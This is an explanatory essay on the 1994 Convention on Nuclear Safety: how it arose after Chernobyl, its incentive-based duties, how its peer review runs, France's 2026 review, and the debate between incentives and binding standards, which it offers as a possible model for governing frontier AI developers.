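# The Convention on Nuclear Safety and its peer review, as a record and as a model for frontier AI

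## How Chernobyl led to a treaty that leaves reactor safety to each state

The Convention on Nuclear Safety is a 1994 treaty on the safety of land-based civil nuclear power plants. It came into force on 24 October 1996 and had 98 contracting parties (the states and the one regional organisation bound by it) in December 2025, according to *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)*, an overview by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, an intergovernmental body in Vienna, is the treaty's secretariat. Each party remains responsible for its own plants, but it must report on how it meets the treaty's obligations and let the other parties review the report, normally every three years.

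The treaty deals with a transboundary hazard. One government licenses a reactor, inspects it and can order it to shut down, but fallout from an accident can reach countries that had no part in those decisions. At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, a reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, roughly 250 miles from what was then the nearest international border. Radioactivity still spread far into Europe, as Washington (1997) recounts in *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime*. The Soviet government made no public announcement until 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

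The accident led the Netherlands to drop its plans for two new reactors. It also led nuclear operators, who had long resisted outside regulation, to reconsider. According to Washington, many in the industry concluded that public opposition would stifle their growth until governments could offer credible assurance against another Chernobyl.

### The two conventions of 1986

After Chernobyl, governments first agreed on what states owe one another when an accident happens. Within five months they had adopted two treaties, described in *Binding Agreements for Nuclear Safety* (Flakus and Johnson, 1998). The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident sets up a mechanism for sharing information quickly. It applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material, and the release has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's radiological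 safety. The Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency requires parties to cooperate with one another and with the IAEA so that help arrives promptly.

Fifty-one countries signed within hours of the two conventions' approval in September 1986. The IAEA had already published guidelines on mutual assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985, but by Washington's account states were not then ready to make either subject legally binding. Even after Chernobyl, they accepted binding obligations only for what happens once something has gone wrong. Neither convention contains rules on how a state should design, license or run a reactor.

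### From a conference in 1991 to a treaty in 1994

The IAEA already had a strong inspection system under its safeguards agreements, which let inspectors visit nuclear facilities to check that nobody was diverting material to weapons. Its powers over safety were much weaker. Its safety standards were binding only on projects it assisted, and other states could choose whether to adopt them. A 1960 document allowed the agency, in some circumstances, to send safety inspectors to projects it assisted, but Washington found that no uninvited inspection had ever taken place. The 1976 revision of the document replaced "inspections" with "safety missions", which took place by invitation.

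In September 1991 the IAEA convened a conference on the future of nuclear power safety, where Klaus Töpfer, Germany's environment minister, proposed a convention. The conference concluded that enforcing safety should be left primarily to the national level, but it also called for an integrated international approach that all governments would adopt. Later that month the IAEA's General Conference, the annual assembly of its member states, passed a resolution inviting the Director General, Hans Blix, to outline the possible elements of a treaty. *International convention on nuclear safety* (Jankowitsch and Flakus, 1994) describes the drafting that followed. A small group of experts advised in December 1991 that the text should stress general principles and procedures over technical detail. A larger group, open to all member states and chaired by Z. Domaratzki of Canada, then met seven times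 between May 1992 and February 1994. Ninety experts from 45 countries came to the first meeting. At the second, in October 1992, the experts agreed that the treaty should have an "incentive character". By the fourth, in May 1993, they had settled the main outstanding issues, including the treaty's scope, which they limited to civil nuclear power plants.

Much of the urgency came from older Soviet-designed reactors operating in eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. *Nuclear Safety* (1993), a report written during the treaty talks by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, describes many of these plants as lacking emergency core cooling, a structure to contain a release, or adequately trained staff. Many were in countries that had no independent or effective regulator. American officials told the GAO that the treaty's main purpose was to get these countries,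 along with developing nations, to commit to improvement. They doubted that governments would sign strict rules that their reactors could not meet.

The GAO also interviewed representatives of 24 countries, 18 of which operated 87 percent of the world's civil nuclear power plants. Representatives of 21 countries wanted a treaty of general principles and opposed any international body with power to enforce it. All but one of those countries had plants running or under construction. The other three had no nuclear power but bordered countries that did, so they faced risk from reactors they did not control. They wanted binding technical standards with an international regulator to oversee them, and two of them also favoured compulsory international inspections.

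Opponents argued that binding standards might infringe sovereignty or conflict with national law, that reactor designs varied too much for one detailed code, and that turning technical standards into treaty language would take years. The United States added that states would agree only on a "lowest common denominator", weaker than many national programmes already required. Officials from two of the three neighbouring countries rejected that last argument, since Western plants already exceeded the proposed international standards and the purpose of a minimum was to improve the plants below it. They had a point, because a minimum does not stop a state from setting stricter rules. The US objection has force only if governments start treating the minimum as enough.

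The worry about participation is harder to dismiss. When the treaty was finished in June 1994, Ukraine's delegate said his country intended to improve all its facilities but would not have the money until its economy stabilised. Fixed deadlines for upgrading would probably have left Ukraine in breach or outside the treaty. But the deputy director of the IAEA's safety division had told the GAO that a convention that failed to address the reactors with perceived deficiencies would be technically flawed.

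More than 80 states sent delegations to the diplomatic conference in Vienna on 14–17 June 1994. The records, printed in the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994), show that some of them wanted a stronger treaty. Austria would have preferred mandatory minimum standards based on IAEA codes, and a regulatory role for the agency like its role in safeguards. Iraq proposed a right to inspect power plants for compliance, and a paragraph on measures against a state that failed to close a plant when it should. The American delegate responded to proposals of this kind by saying that safety regulation was the business of national governments and that detailed technical provisions would intrude on it. Brazil's delegate wanted consultations that would build a safety culture "through education without mandatory or punitive measures", and she insisted that the treaty should not infringe on its parties'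 sovereignty.

Romania took a position between these. Its delegate said that treating safety as an exclusively national matter was unacceptable, but supported the incentive approach because it would bring in more countries. Austria accepted the draft as the best available compromise, on the understanding that further agreements would follow. The Swiss delegate preferred an imperfect convention to none. The conference adopted the text without a vote on 17 June.

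### What the parties must do

Articles 4 to 19 contain the substantive duties. Most of them require each party to "take the appropriate steps to ensure" some result. The duty is legally binding, but the party has wide room to decide which steps are appropriate. The U.S. Department of State's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1995), the explanation sent to the Senate before ratification, likewise states that the treaty requires steps intended to ensure safety but does not set standards that the parties must meet.

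Article 6 covers existing plants, including the Soviet-designed reactors that had worried the negotiators. A party must review the safety of its plants as soon as possible after the treaty takes effect for it. Where necessary, it must make "all reasonably practicable improvements" as a matter of urgency. If it cannot bring a plant up to the required level, it should carry out plans to shut the plant down as soon as practically possible. The timing may take account of energy supply, alternatives, and social, environmental and economic effects. The treaty uses "shall" for the duty to improve a plant but "should" for closing one. The State Department's summary for senators is firmer, stating that a party "must" implement plans to close such a plant.

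Two delegations had sought opposite changes to this article. Turkey, which had no nuclear power plants but had nuclear facilities across its borders, wanted immediate closure regardless of economic or social considerations. Ukraine wanted to make weighing those considerations compulsory. Neither delegation got what it asked for, and the final text contains no deadline.

Articles 7 to 9 concern the national system of control. Each party must have:

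- national safety requirements, and a licensing system that forbids anyone to operate a plant without a licence;
- inspections, and enforcement that extends to suspending or revoking a licence;
- a regulatory body, the authority that licenses and regulates plants, with adequate powers, competence, money and staff;
- an effective separation between that body's functions and those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy;
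- an operator, the licence holder, that bears prime responsibility for the plant's safety.

The treaty therefore gives each state's own regulator the powers that Iraq wanted at the international level, to inspect plants and act against those that fall short. Much then depends on whether that regulator is independent and competent, which is presumably why Article 8 covers both.

Articles 10 to 13 cover priority for safety, funding, qualified staff, the limits of human performance, and quality assurance. Article 14 requires comprehensive safety assessments before a plant is built, before it starts up, and throughout its life. The assessments must account for operating experience and significant new safety information, and the regulator oversees their review. Testing and inspection must confirm that the plant and its operation still match the design and national requirements. Article 15 limits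 radiation exposure but relies on national dose limits, which Turkey's delegate found disappointing.

The Convention mainly entitles neighbouring states to information. Under Article 16, a party must have emergency plans for the plant and its surroundings and test them routinely. It must also give appropriate information to its own population and to the authorities of nearby states that an emergency would be likely to affect. A party without plants must prepare and test emergency plans for its own territory if a nearby plant could affect it. Article 17 requires procedures for evaluating a proposed site and for re-evaluating the relevant factors as needed afterwards. It also requires procedures for consulting nearby parties that the plant would be likely to affect and, on request, giving them "the necessary information" to make their own assessment.

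A neighbour can therefore ask questions and do its own calculations, but it cannot veto the plant. The Czech delegation found "necessary information" too vague and suggested giving the neighbour the results of the host state's own evaluations, but the final text kept the phrase. Indonesia asked for a definition of "vicinity". The treaty has none, although Chernobyl had shown how far the affected area can stretch.

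Articles 18 and 19 cover engineering and daily operation. A plant's design must provide several reliable layers of protection against a release, known as defence in depth, and must use technology proven by experience or qualified by testing or analysis. Permission to start operating must be based on a safety analysis and a commissioning programme showing that the plant as built meets its design and safety requirements. Operators must then work within defined limits, follow approved procedures and report significant incidents to the regulator in a timely manner. The treaty also requires programmes for learning from operating experience, and for sharing important lessons with other operators, regulators and international bodies through existing channels. It does not prescribe a particular reactor design or set a numerical limit on the probability of an accident.

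### National responsibility and the meaning of an incentive convention

The preamble explains why the duties take this form. It reaffirms that responsibility for nuclear safety "rests with the State having jurisdiction over a nuclear installation", and it recognises that accidents can have transboundary impacts. The drafters kept responsibility with the state and addressed the transboundary risk through international cooperation, in which each state makes its own decisions and then accounts for them to the others. The draft before the conference had assigned responsibility to the state where an installation "is located". The change to "jurisdiction" may have seemed minor in 1994, but a plant located in one country can be controlled by another if a foreign army occupies it.

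Another paragraph of the preamble commits the parties to the application of fundamental safety principles "rather than of detailed safety standards". It also mentions internationally formulated guidelines, updated from time to time, that can show what a high level of safety currently involves. Some countries in the working group had wanted to measure progress against such standards. The United States and others resisted giving them special recognition in the text, and the preamble treats them as guidance.

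The treaty is, in its own words, an "incentive Convention", meaning that it relies on reporting, peer pressure and learning, with no sanctions or compulsory inspection. Its duties are still legally binding. Stoiber (1994), in *Status of the International Nuclear Safety Convention (INSC)*, a paper for the heads of the US nuclear regulator, called the obligations in the draft "comprehensive and mandatory". Blix, opening the conference, acknowledged that the practical difference between well-developed recommendations and a binding treaty was "perhaps not very great", though he thought that states felt considerably more committed to a treaty. According to the State Department's account, poorer performers were expected to join early, accept the principles, and improve over time through their own efforts and repeated review.

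Some writers on AI governance now propose the same arrangement for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI systems at or near the highest capability reached so far. The idea appeals because the political problem looks similar. A few states have jurisdiction over these companies, but a serious failure, such as a system that attacks computer networks or helps someone make a biological weapon, could harm people anywhere. Governments that would refuse foreign inspectors or a binding international code might still agree to regulate their own developers, report on how they do it, and answer other governments' questions. States with nuclear reactors accepted roughly those terms in 1994.

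## How the peer review works, from national report to public summary

Article 5 of the Convention requires each party to submit reports, and Articles 20 to 28 provide for the meetings at which the other parties discuss them. The treaty leaves most of the procedure to the parties, who have set it out in three documents that the IAEA publishes as information circulars (INFCIRC). The IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Rules of Procedure and Financial Rules* (2025), INFCIRC/573, covers voting, attendance and records. The IAEA's *Guidelines regarding National Reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2025), INFCIRC/572, covers the contents of the reports. INFCIRC/571 covers the review itself. The parties can change any of these documents only by consensus.

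The third document was revised recently. Revision 8 is the IAEA's *Guidelines regarding the Review Process under the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2023). Revision 9, whose Chinese edition is the IAEA's *《核安全公约》审议过程细则* (2025), applied to the April 2026 meeting. Revision 9 followed an extraordinary meeting of the parties on 3–4 September 2024, which was meant to maintain the long-term balance between the Convention's effectiveness and its efficiency, according to the IAEA's announcement, *Third Extraordinary Meeting of the Contracting Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety*. That balance is hard to maintain because every new party adds a report to a meeting that still lasts two weeks.

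The dates below for the most recent review cycle come from the Contracting Parties' *Summary Report* (2026).

| Step | Time before the review meeting | Date in the latest cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational meeting | About 19 months | 5 September 2024 |
| Deadline for national reports | 7.5 months | 1 September 2025 |
| Deadline for written questions | 4 months | 15 December 2025 |
| Deadline for written answers | 1 month | 16 March 2026 |
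| Review meeting in Vienna | | 13–24 April 2026 |

### Country groups and their officers

At the organisational meeting, the parties divide into country groups and elect the officers who will run the review. The groups are "vertical", meaning that each examines the whole reports of a limited number of countries. Before the first review meeting in 1999, the parties had also considered "horizontal" groups, each of which would have discussed one subject, such as siting, in every country's report. With vertical groups, delegations need fewer experts and a group can see how the parts of a national system fit together, but no group compares all the parties on the same subject.

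Revision 8 ranked the parties by the number of plants they had in operation and put each of the top countries in a different group. It assigned the other parties with plants by lot. With seven groups, the countries with the seven largest nuclear programmes would therefore never have reviewed one another as full members.

The extraordinary meeting replaced this method. Revision 9 sorts the parties into four categories:

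- parties with large nuclear programmes;
- parties with small programmes, including those still building their first plant;
- parties without plants that have declared plans for some, or that volunteer to report on other kinds of civil reactor;
- parties without plants or plans that report only on their emergency preparedness, the minimum under Article 16.

The parties then draw lots within each category in turn to spread its members across the groups. If three of the seven largest programmes land in one group, the parties start the draw again. Two can now share a group, which should help, since regulators of large reactor fleets probably know best what to ask one another. Each group should also contain at least four parties with operating plants. *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), by France's nuclear regulator, ASNR, lists the 14 members of one of the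 seven groups in 2026. Canada, Ukraine, Romania, Slovenia and Armenia operate nuclear power plants, while the other nine members, including Poland, Ghana and Iceland, do not.

Each group has a chairperson, a vice-chairperson, a coordinator who sorts the written questions, and a rapporteur who drafts the results. They come from the parties, and none may serve in their own country's group, so a French rapporteur, for example, cannot draft the review of France. The guidelines also call for vice-chairpersons and rapporteurs with no personal or national vested interest in any country in their group.

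The IAEA's part is mostly administrative. Under the IAEA rules of procedure, it runs a secure database, provides interpreters, keeps the records, and pays for the meeting rooms from its regular budget. Each party pays for its own delegation and report. The one substantive contribution mentioned in the guidelines is a report on significant safety issues in general, which the agency prepares if the parties ask for it.

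### Reports, questions and answers

A national report is a self-assessment. The non-binding annex to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Final Act* (1994) called for each report to take the obligations one by one and show how the country had met them, or admit where it had not and describe the measures taken or planned. The present IAEA guidelines on national reports keep the article-by-article structure and suggest about 150 pages, without annexes, for a country with operating plants. Under the guidelines, reports should distinguish what national rules require from what has actually happened, and the regulator's actions from those of the licence holders. They should also give the government's position on the continued operation of the country's plants, including any that do not comply with Articles 10 to 19.

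These are recommendations, and the rules of procedure give each party the right to choose the form, length and structure it thinks necessary. The guidelines also allow it to present safety through aggregated data and overall trends, and to discuss individual plants "where appropriate". A reviewer in another country may therefore learn little about a particular reactor, even from a report that describes the regulatory system in detail.

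The regulator normally prepares the report, and it should involve the operators. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American plants, wrote *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026) with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body set up by the companies that run the plants. Some participants see this preparation as a large part of the benefit. In the IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety 30 Years of Enhancing Nuclear Safety Worldwide*, Mikuláš Turner, Slovakia's national contact for the Convention, called a thorough self-assessment "an important part" of the exercise.

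Once the reports are in the database, any party, including one without nuclear plants, has about three and a half months to put written questions to any other party, in its own country group or another. A group considers a late question only if its chairperson and the country concerned agree. Parties can also use a template for broader comments, which covers whether the report explains how the country meets its obligations, whether the country has dealt with the points from its last review, and whether it could have done more.

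The coordinator then groups the questions by article, looks for trends, and sends the analysis to the country concerned for clarification. The coordinator distributes the analysis two months before the meeting, and written answers are due a month later. Meanwhile the rapporteur drafts a country review report on each member of the group, using the questions, the comments and the coordinator's analysis. Revision 8 let members of the group, particularly the country under review, comment on the first draft. Revision 9 extends the right to comment to all the parties. The draft goes into the database two weeks before the meeting, so delegations already have a text to amend when they arrive.

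### Two weeks in Vienna

After a short opening session, the parties split into their country groups. In 2026 the groups met on five days. 79 parties presented reports to seven groups, so each group covered a little more than two countries a day. The extraordinary meeting had shortened the sessions, and they generally finished on time.

A session begins with a presentation by the country under review, whose regulator should lead the delegation. The country then answers the substantive written questions, and discussion follows. Members of the group take part fully. A party that the draw has put in another group, such as a neighbour worried about a plant across its border, may join the discussion of a report if it submitted substantive written questions or comments on that report by the four-month deadline. Otherwise it may only watch. IAEA staff attend to assist with the session, but international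 organisations that the parties invite as observers can attend only the plenary sessions.

The group then settles the text of the country review report. Under the definitions in revision 9, it can attach four labels to what it has heard:

- A challenge is a difficult issue for the country, which may be a demanding task beyond its day-to-day work or a weakness that it needs to remedy.
- A suggestion is an action needed to improve how the country implements its obligations.
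- A good practice is a new or revised practice that contributes significantly to safety, that at least one party has proved, and that few others have adopted.
- An area of good performance is a significant achievement for that country, though others may have done the same.

All four require consensus among the members of the group. The country under review is a member, and no rule excludes it from the decision, so in principle it can block a criticism it does not accept. According to the guidelines, the country has in many cases already identified the challenge itself. This could mean that the process rewards candour, or that groups mostly record what governments are willing to admit. To tell which, an outsider would need to compare the first draft with the final text, but the final text is in a restricted database, and the draft is either kept there too or removed when the final version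 replaces it.

Groups produce criticism as well as praise. In 2026 they recorded 164 challenges and 57 suggestions, alongside 22 good practices and 207 areas of good performance. Each country that presented received an average of about two challenges and less than one suggestion. The extraordinary meeting introduced checklists to help groups award the two favourable labels consistently, but the parties still noted that methods and results differed from group to group.

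Revision 9 also changes what a country review report should contain. Under revision 8, the report had to include points of disagreement and highlight areas of concern, and it was supposed to comment on the quality and transparency of the national report. The new list of recommended contents omits all three. It covers the country's nuclear programme, progress since the last meeting, other safety achievements, planned improvements, a factual statement on the Vienna Declaration (a non-binding set of safety principles from 2015), the four labels, and overall conclusions. Because the list is only a recommendation, a group could still record a disagreement, but it is no longer explicitly told to.

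In the second week all the parties meet again. Each rapporteur summarises the findings on the countries in their group, including points of agreement and disagreement. Those countries can reply, and other parties can comment. The parties end the meeting by adopting a summary report, again by consensus.

### Follow-up, and what the review cannot do

In its next national report, a country should describe what it has done about any challenge or suggestion from the previous review. The coordinator looks at the progress, and the new country review report records it along with any conclusion the group has reached. The rules of procedure require a party to report "any action taken" on an earlier recommendation, but not to take any action.

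This is the only follow-up the guidelines provide for, and it is slow. The parties have set the next review meeting for 9–20 April 2029, so on the usual calendar their reports will be due in late August 2028, about 28 months after the last meeting closed. If a country has made no progress by then, its group can record the same challenge again, but the procedure has no stronger measure, even the second or third time.

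The delegates work from documents and from what the country's representatives tell them, and they don't visit plants as part of the review. They can therefore find a gap in an account more easily than a false statement in it. Countries can separately choose to invite foreign experts to inspect a plant or examine a regulator, and the guidelines strongly encourage countries that do so to include the results in their reports.

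None of the four labels amounts to a finding that a country has broken the treaty. A suggestion comes closest, because it concerns how a country implements an obligation, but it identifies an improvement and leaves open whether the country is in breach. If parties disagree over how to interpret or apply the Convention, Article 29 requires them to consult one another within a meeting of the parties to try to resolve the matter. If they fail, the treaty provides no court, arbitrator or penalty. The parties can call an extraordinary meeting under Article 23, but substantive decisions there also need consensus.

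The drafters intended these limits. The annex to the IAEA Final Act states that nothing in the Convention's implementation should "dilute the national responsibility for nuclear safety". Under the same annex, the experts were still expected to look for problems, concerns, uncertainties and omissions in the reports and to concentrate on the most significant.

### What the public sees

Article 27 protects confidential information and makes the debates on national reports confidential. The IAEA makes no voice recordings of country group sessions. It stores the country review reports and the rapporteurs' reports, which only the parties can access. Journalists may attend the opening session and the adoption of the summary report, and the officers hold a press conference at the end.

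Under Article 25, the parties must adopt by consensus, and publish, a document on the issues discussed and the conclusions reached. Revision 9 focuses this summary report on "major common issues", meaning important safety matters that many parties share, and encourages parties to address them in their next reports. The issues in 2026 included the loss of experienced staff, extreme weather and unreliable supply chains. The summary names parties that failed to submit a report or answer the questions they received, but it describes concerns and good practices without naming the countries involved, so readers cannot tell from it which countries face serious safety challenges.

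National reports contain much more detail, and access to them has improved. In July 2017 Ramzi Jammal, the Canadian regulator who presided over that year's review meeting, announced that every party's report was public for the first time. The reports came from 78 countries and Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, according to World Nuclear News' *Greater transparency for nuclear safety convention*. Only 36 countries and Euratom had published theirs at the previous meeting in 2014. Under the guidelines, the IAEA now posts each report within 90 days after the meeting unless the country objects.

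Late publication limits what outsiders can contribute. By the April 2026 meeting, only 12 parties had put their reports on the IAEA's public website, though some others had used national sites. The NRC finished the American report in August 2025 but gives its publication date as May 2026, a month after the review. If an independent engineer spots an omission in a report released that late, no delegation can raise it until the next cycle. The guidelines also encourage, but do not require, parties to publish the questions they received and their answers, without naming the countries that asked.

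### France's review in 2026

Because the country review reports are confidential, the results of a country's review become public mainly when that country publishes them. France's regulator, ASNR, published France's results in May 2026. ASNR had prepared the national report. A team drawn mostly from its regional divisions then read other countries' reports and sent questions and comments to more than 80 countries. France received over 240 questions, more than 4 percent of the 5,481 that all the parties submitted. ASNR's departments and the French operators wrote the answers.

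France presented its report to its country group on 17 April. ASNR's deputy director general described the regulatory system and recent progress, an executive of the state-owned operator EDF gave the company's view, and ASNR's president closed. The discussion covered safety improvements to existing reactors, a reform of French nuclear oversight, and skills.

The group credited France with one good practice, the nuclear industry's plan to anticipate its future need for skilled staff. It also identified nine areas of good performance. One was using experience from the EPR, France's current large reactor design, to develop its successor. Others included the efforts to bring older reactors as close as possible to the safety level of new ones and the use of artificial intelligence to review the letters that follow inspections.

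ASNR also lists two "key issues", which appear to correspond to challenges. One is reviewing several applications to build reactors at the same time, including France's first for a small modular design. The other is the position ASNR will take on running existing reactors beyond 60 years. Both are substantial problems for a regulator with limited staff, but ASNR almost certainly knew about them already. The review's contribution was to put them on record in front of other regulators, which can ask in 2029 how France has dealt with them.

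## The dispute over incentives and binding safety standards

France's regulator almost certainly knew about its two main difficulties before other countries reviewed its report. Supporters of the Convention think this is acceptable because a government does much of the useful work when it examines its own system and prepares to explain it. Critics answer that a review that depends on what governments admit will be weakest where safety is worst. The disagreement predates the treaty but became urgent after March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami led to three meltdowns at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant and about 160,000 people fled. Switzerland then tried to add a binding safety objective to the Convention.

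### The case for incentives

The case for incentives begins with self-interest. A country that suffers a reactor accident loses land, electricity and public trust, so its government has strong reasons to prevent one, whatever a treaty requires. According to Washington, this idea settled the negotiators' argument over monitoring. Those who wanted mandatory international controls and those who preferred incentives agreed that states' enlightened self-interest would be "stronger than any form of outside control devised under international law", a proposition she takes from Odette Jankowitsch, secretary to the drafting group.

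Peer review should strengthen that self-interest. Washington compared it with review in science and medicine, where a profession defines a group of equals and penalizes members who fall short in front of them. A researcher who presents poor data may lose promotions and grants. Washington also thought that even countries with safety problems would listen to peers, who know the practical difficulties of running a reactor. The comparison is imperfect because a scientific community controls jobs and money that its members want, and foreign regulators control neither.

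On this account, much of the benefit comes while officials are writing the national report, before anyone meets. When 45 parties held the first review meeting in April 1999, they found that this self-assessment had already led many of them to take steps to improve, according to the conclusions the IAEA published. Because the treaty relies on incentives, they also agreed to treat the 1999 meeting as a baseline and to look for successive improvements at later ones. A country with poor reactors could therefore join without failing immediately, and its peers would judge it by whether it had improved.

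The 1999 conclusions contain criticism of unnamed countries. Some had faced questions about their regulator's independence, staffing and funding. Several still had significant upgrades to make, and at some plants the containment, the structure meant to hold in a release, would not have met current standards. The parties asked for more information on these points in the next reports. But the conclusions do not list the steps that self-assessment had prompted, so the claim that it prompted them rests on the participants' word. The claim is still plausible, because a government that has to describe its regulator's independence in writing may notice that the regulator is not very independent.

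Article 27, which keeps the debates private, has a related defence. An official who expects an answer to appear in the newspapers, or in a lawsuit against an operator, will probably be less frank. The parties called their discussions "very open" in 1999 and "lively and frank" in 2026, but outsiders cannot check either description.

Washington favoured incentives but did not accept this argument. She wanted the parties to reach hard conclusions and name the countries concerned. She did think publicity had a drawback for the IAEA's voluntary visits to plants, because an operator that fears a bad published review can choose not to invite one. A party to the Convention must submit to review, so it has less room to avoid publicity in that way, but it can still write a blander report.

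Supporters also argue that modest duties bring in more countries. Fifty states had ratified the Convention by April 1999. By early 2015 it had 77 parties, including every country with nuclear power plants except Iran (Hibbs 2015, *A Failed Effort to Toughen Nuclear Safety Standards*). A stricter treaty might have covered only the countries that already ran their reactors well. Even with these modest duties, the United States, which signed in September 1994, did not ratify until 9 April 1999, three days before the first review meeting and too late to take part as a full party.

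The last part of the case concerns why states fail to comply. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argued that states generally keep their treaties. They attributed most violations to ambiguous treaty language, governments' lack of money or skill, and the time that large changes take, rather than to a decision to cheat. The remedy is to manage compliance by clarifying the duties, helping the states that struggle, and keeping every party talking about its progress. Other scholars call this the managerial school.

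The Convention's early years fit that description well. The phrase "appropriate steps" is ambiguous. In 1999 some parties reported that they could not afford upgrades, and some regulators paid their staff far less than the industry did, which makes it hard to keep good inspectors. A fine would have left such a regulator with even less money.

Washington also thought that states in 1994 did not yet agree firmly enough on safety norms to support anything stronger than peer review. She predicted that repeated review would build that agreement and that the parties' obligations could then become firmer. She therefore saw the incentive approach partly as a stage on the way to stricter duties. The Swiss proposal, made nearly twenty years after the treaty, is a fair test of whether the parties had moved in that direction.

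### The case for binding standards and compulsory inspection

Critics first object that the countries under review supply the information themselves. The parties acknowledged in 1999 that the review had to rely on the accuracy and completeness of that information, and that it was not their task to review individual plants. If a government has misjudged one of its own reactors, its report will repeat the mistake. Compulsory inspection would give reviewers evidence of their own. The critics' favourite example is Japan's 2010 national report, which, as Hibbs recalls, stated shortly before the Fukushima accident that Japan "has ensured implementation of the CNS".

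A second complaint is that consensus lets the country under review hold out for softer wording. Washington foresaw that reviewers might also be too lenient without any pressure from that country, which she called "under enforcement". She suggested that experts may sympathise too readily with a colleague's difficulties, hope for the same leniency when their own turn comes, or avoid public remarks that draw attention to the dangers of nuclear energy. Inspectors from a permanent international body would have less reason to trade favours, although they too could be reluctant to offend the governments that fund them.

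Critics also dispute whether good compliance shows that enforcement is unnecessary. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) largely accepts the managerial school's observation that states comply well with little enforcement, but argues that they may do so because most treaties require little beyond what they would have done anyway. Nearly every driver would obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour without any police, but we could not infer from this how many would obey a limit of 50. On this view, the important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

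Critics therefore expect deeper agreements to need stronger enforcement, because a state gains more by breaking a demanding promise than an easy one. A treaty that imposes modest duties does not test that expectation.

The Convention's depth is hard to measure because nobody knows what governments would have done without it. After Chernobyl, many governments and operators had reasons to upgrade their plants even without a treaty. The depth must have varied from country to country, since Articles 7 to 9 called for new laws and a new institution in a former Soviet republic with no independent regulator but described much of what already existed in France or the United States. Hibbs thinks that the Convention may well have raised safety standards worldwide but that its success "can't really be quantified", which leaves the objection by Downs and colleagues neither confirmed nor refuted.

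The two schools may also be describing different states. The managerial remedies make sense for governments that want to comply but lack the means. Other governments have the means but would lose by doing what their neighbours want, and hazards that cross borders create this conflict even when every government is competent and honest.

### An example with numbers

In a hypothetical example, a country has an old reactor with expected accident damage (the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do) of 100 units over the plant's remaining life. Half of the damage would fall on the country and half on its neighbours. An upgrade costing 60 units would eliminate the risk.

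The upgrade is worth buying for the countries as a group, because it costs 60 and prevents damage of 100. But the country with the reactor would pay the full 60 and avoid only 50 in damage to itself, leaving it 10 worse off. A government that considers only its own population would therefore decline. Peer review can change that decision only if it makes the upgrade worth at least 10 more to that government.

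Reputation could supply the missing incentive if the government would pay 10 to avoid foreign criticism. The criticism would have to reach people who can influence the decision, such as voters, investors or a finance minister. But the Convention keeps country review reports confidential, so most of the embarrassment falls on the officials in the room, who may not control the budget. Reputation probably works better for cheap measures, such as rewriting an emergency procedure, than for expensive ones, such as rebuilding part of a plant.

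Advice works by lowering the cost of upgrading or correcting the government's estimate of the damage from an accident. If foreign experts know how to achieve the same result for 45, the country gains 5 by upgrading. It also gains 5 if they show that an accident would do damage of 65 at home, when the government had assumed 50. Peer review is useful in such cases, since governments do misjudge risks and overpay for solutions. But if the original figures were correct and nobody knows a cheaper method, the country still declines to upgrade.

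Aid is the most direct answer. The neighbours save 50 if the upgrade goes ahead. If they contributed 20 towards it, they would still gain 30, and the country with the reactor would gain 10. But each neighbour would prefer another to pay, and a government that expects a contribution has a reason to delay upgrades it would otherwise fund itself.

The 1994 negotiators did not solve this problem. According to Washington, most developing countries and China considered assistance essential to the Convention, while the major industrialised countries feared that such a provision would oblige them to provide it. The final text promotes technical cooperation but creates no separate duty to assist. She also notes that the negotiators softened the language on closing reactors because some states said they could not afford closure without compensation. Aid is an even less likely remedy where the old reactors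 belong to a rich country, since Canada and Mexico, for example, are unlikely to pay American utilities to upgrade their plants.

A binding rule could work where peer pressure fails. In the example, suppose the neighbour has an identical reactor that threatens the first country in the same way. If neither upgrades, each bears expected damage of 100, half from its own plant and half from the other's. If both upgrade, each pays 60 and suffers no damage. Yet each would do better still if only the other upgraded, because it would then bear 50 instead of 60. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty solves it if a country that breaks its promise loses more than the 10 it gains by not upgrading.

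That solution works only if both sides have something to trade. Austria, which has renounced nuclear power, cannot offer to upgrade a reactor in return for a neighbour's upgrade, so it has to rely on persuasion, money or some unrelated bargain.

In the same example, if 70 of the 100 units of damage fell at home, the country's own incentives would be enough to make it upgrade without a treaty. The people who fled after Fukushima lived in Japan, and Japan bore most of the losses. Japan's failure to prevent the accident therefore looks more like misjudged risk or weak regulation than a decision to let foreigners bear the damage. Reviewers with good information might have helped with that kind of failure, so Fukushima tests whether peer review can find problems more than whether it can overcome conflicting interests.

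### Switzerland's proposal and the objections to it

Right after Fukushima, Russia and Switzerland proposed making the IAEA's peer reviews and safety standards compulsory, and the IAEA put forward similar ideas. According to Hibbs, countries including China, India and the United States rejected these proposals as an intrusion on their sovereignty.

Switzerland returned in December 2013 with a narrower proposal, a new paragraph for Article 18, which covers design and construction. The Contracting Parties' report on the conference that followed reproduces the text. It would have required designers and builders of nuclear plants to aim at preventing accidents and, if one happened, at mitigating its effects and "avoiding releases of radionuclides causing long-term off-site contamination". The same objectives would have applied to existing plants, to "identify and implement appropriate safety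 improvements".

The amendment's second sentence caused most of the dispute. Article 6 already required "all reasonably practicable improvements" to existing plants, but it did not specify what the improvements should achieve. The amendment would have given them a specific aim, that even a serious accident should not leave the surrounding land contaminated for years. It set no numerical limit, and the word "appropriate" left regulators some discretion. Switzerland had also wanted to prevent more "Generation-II" reactors, an older class of designs, from being built. That idea was dropped in early discussions because the term was ambiguous, as World Nuclear News' *Regulators decide against convention change* reports.

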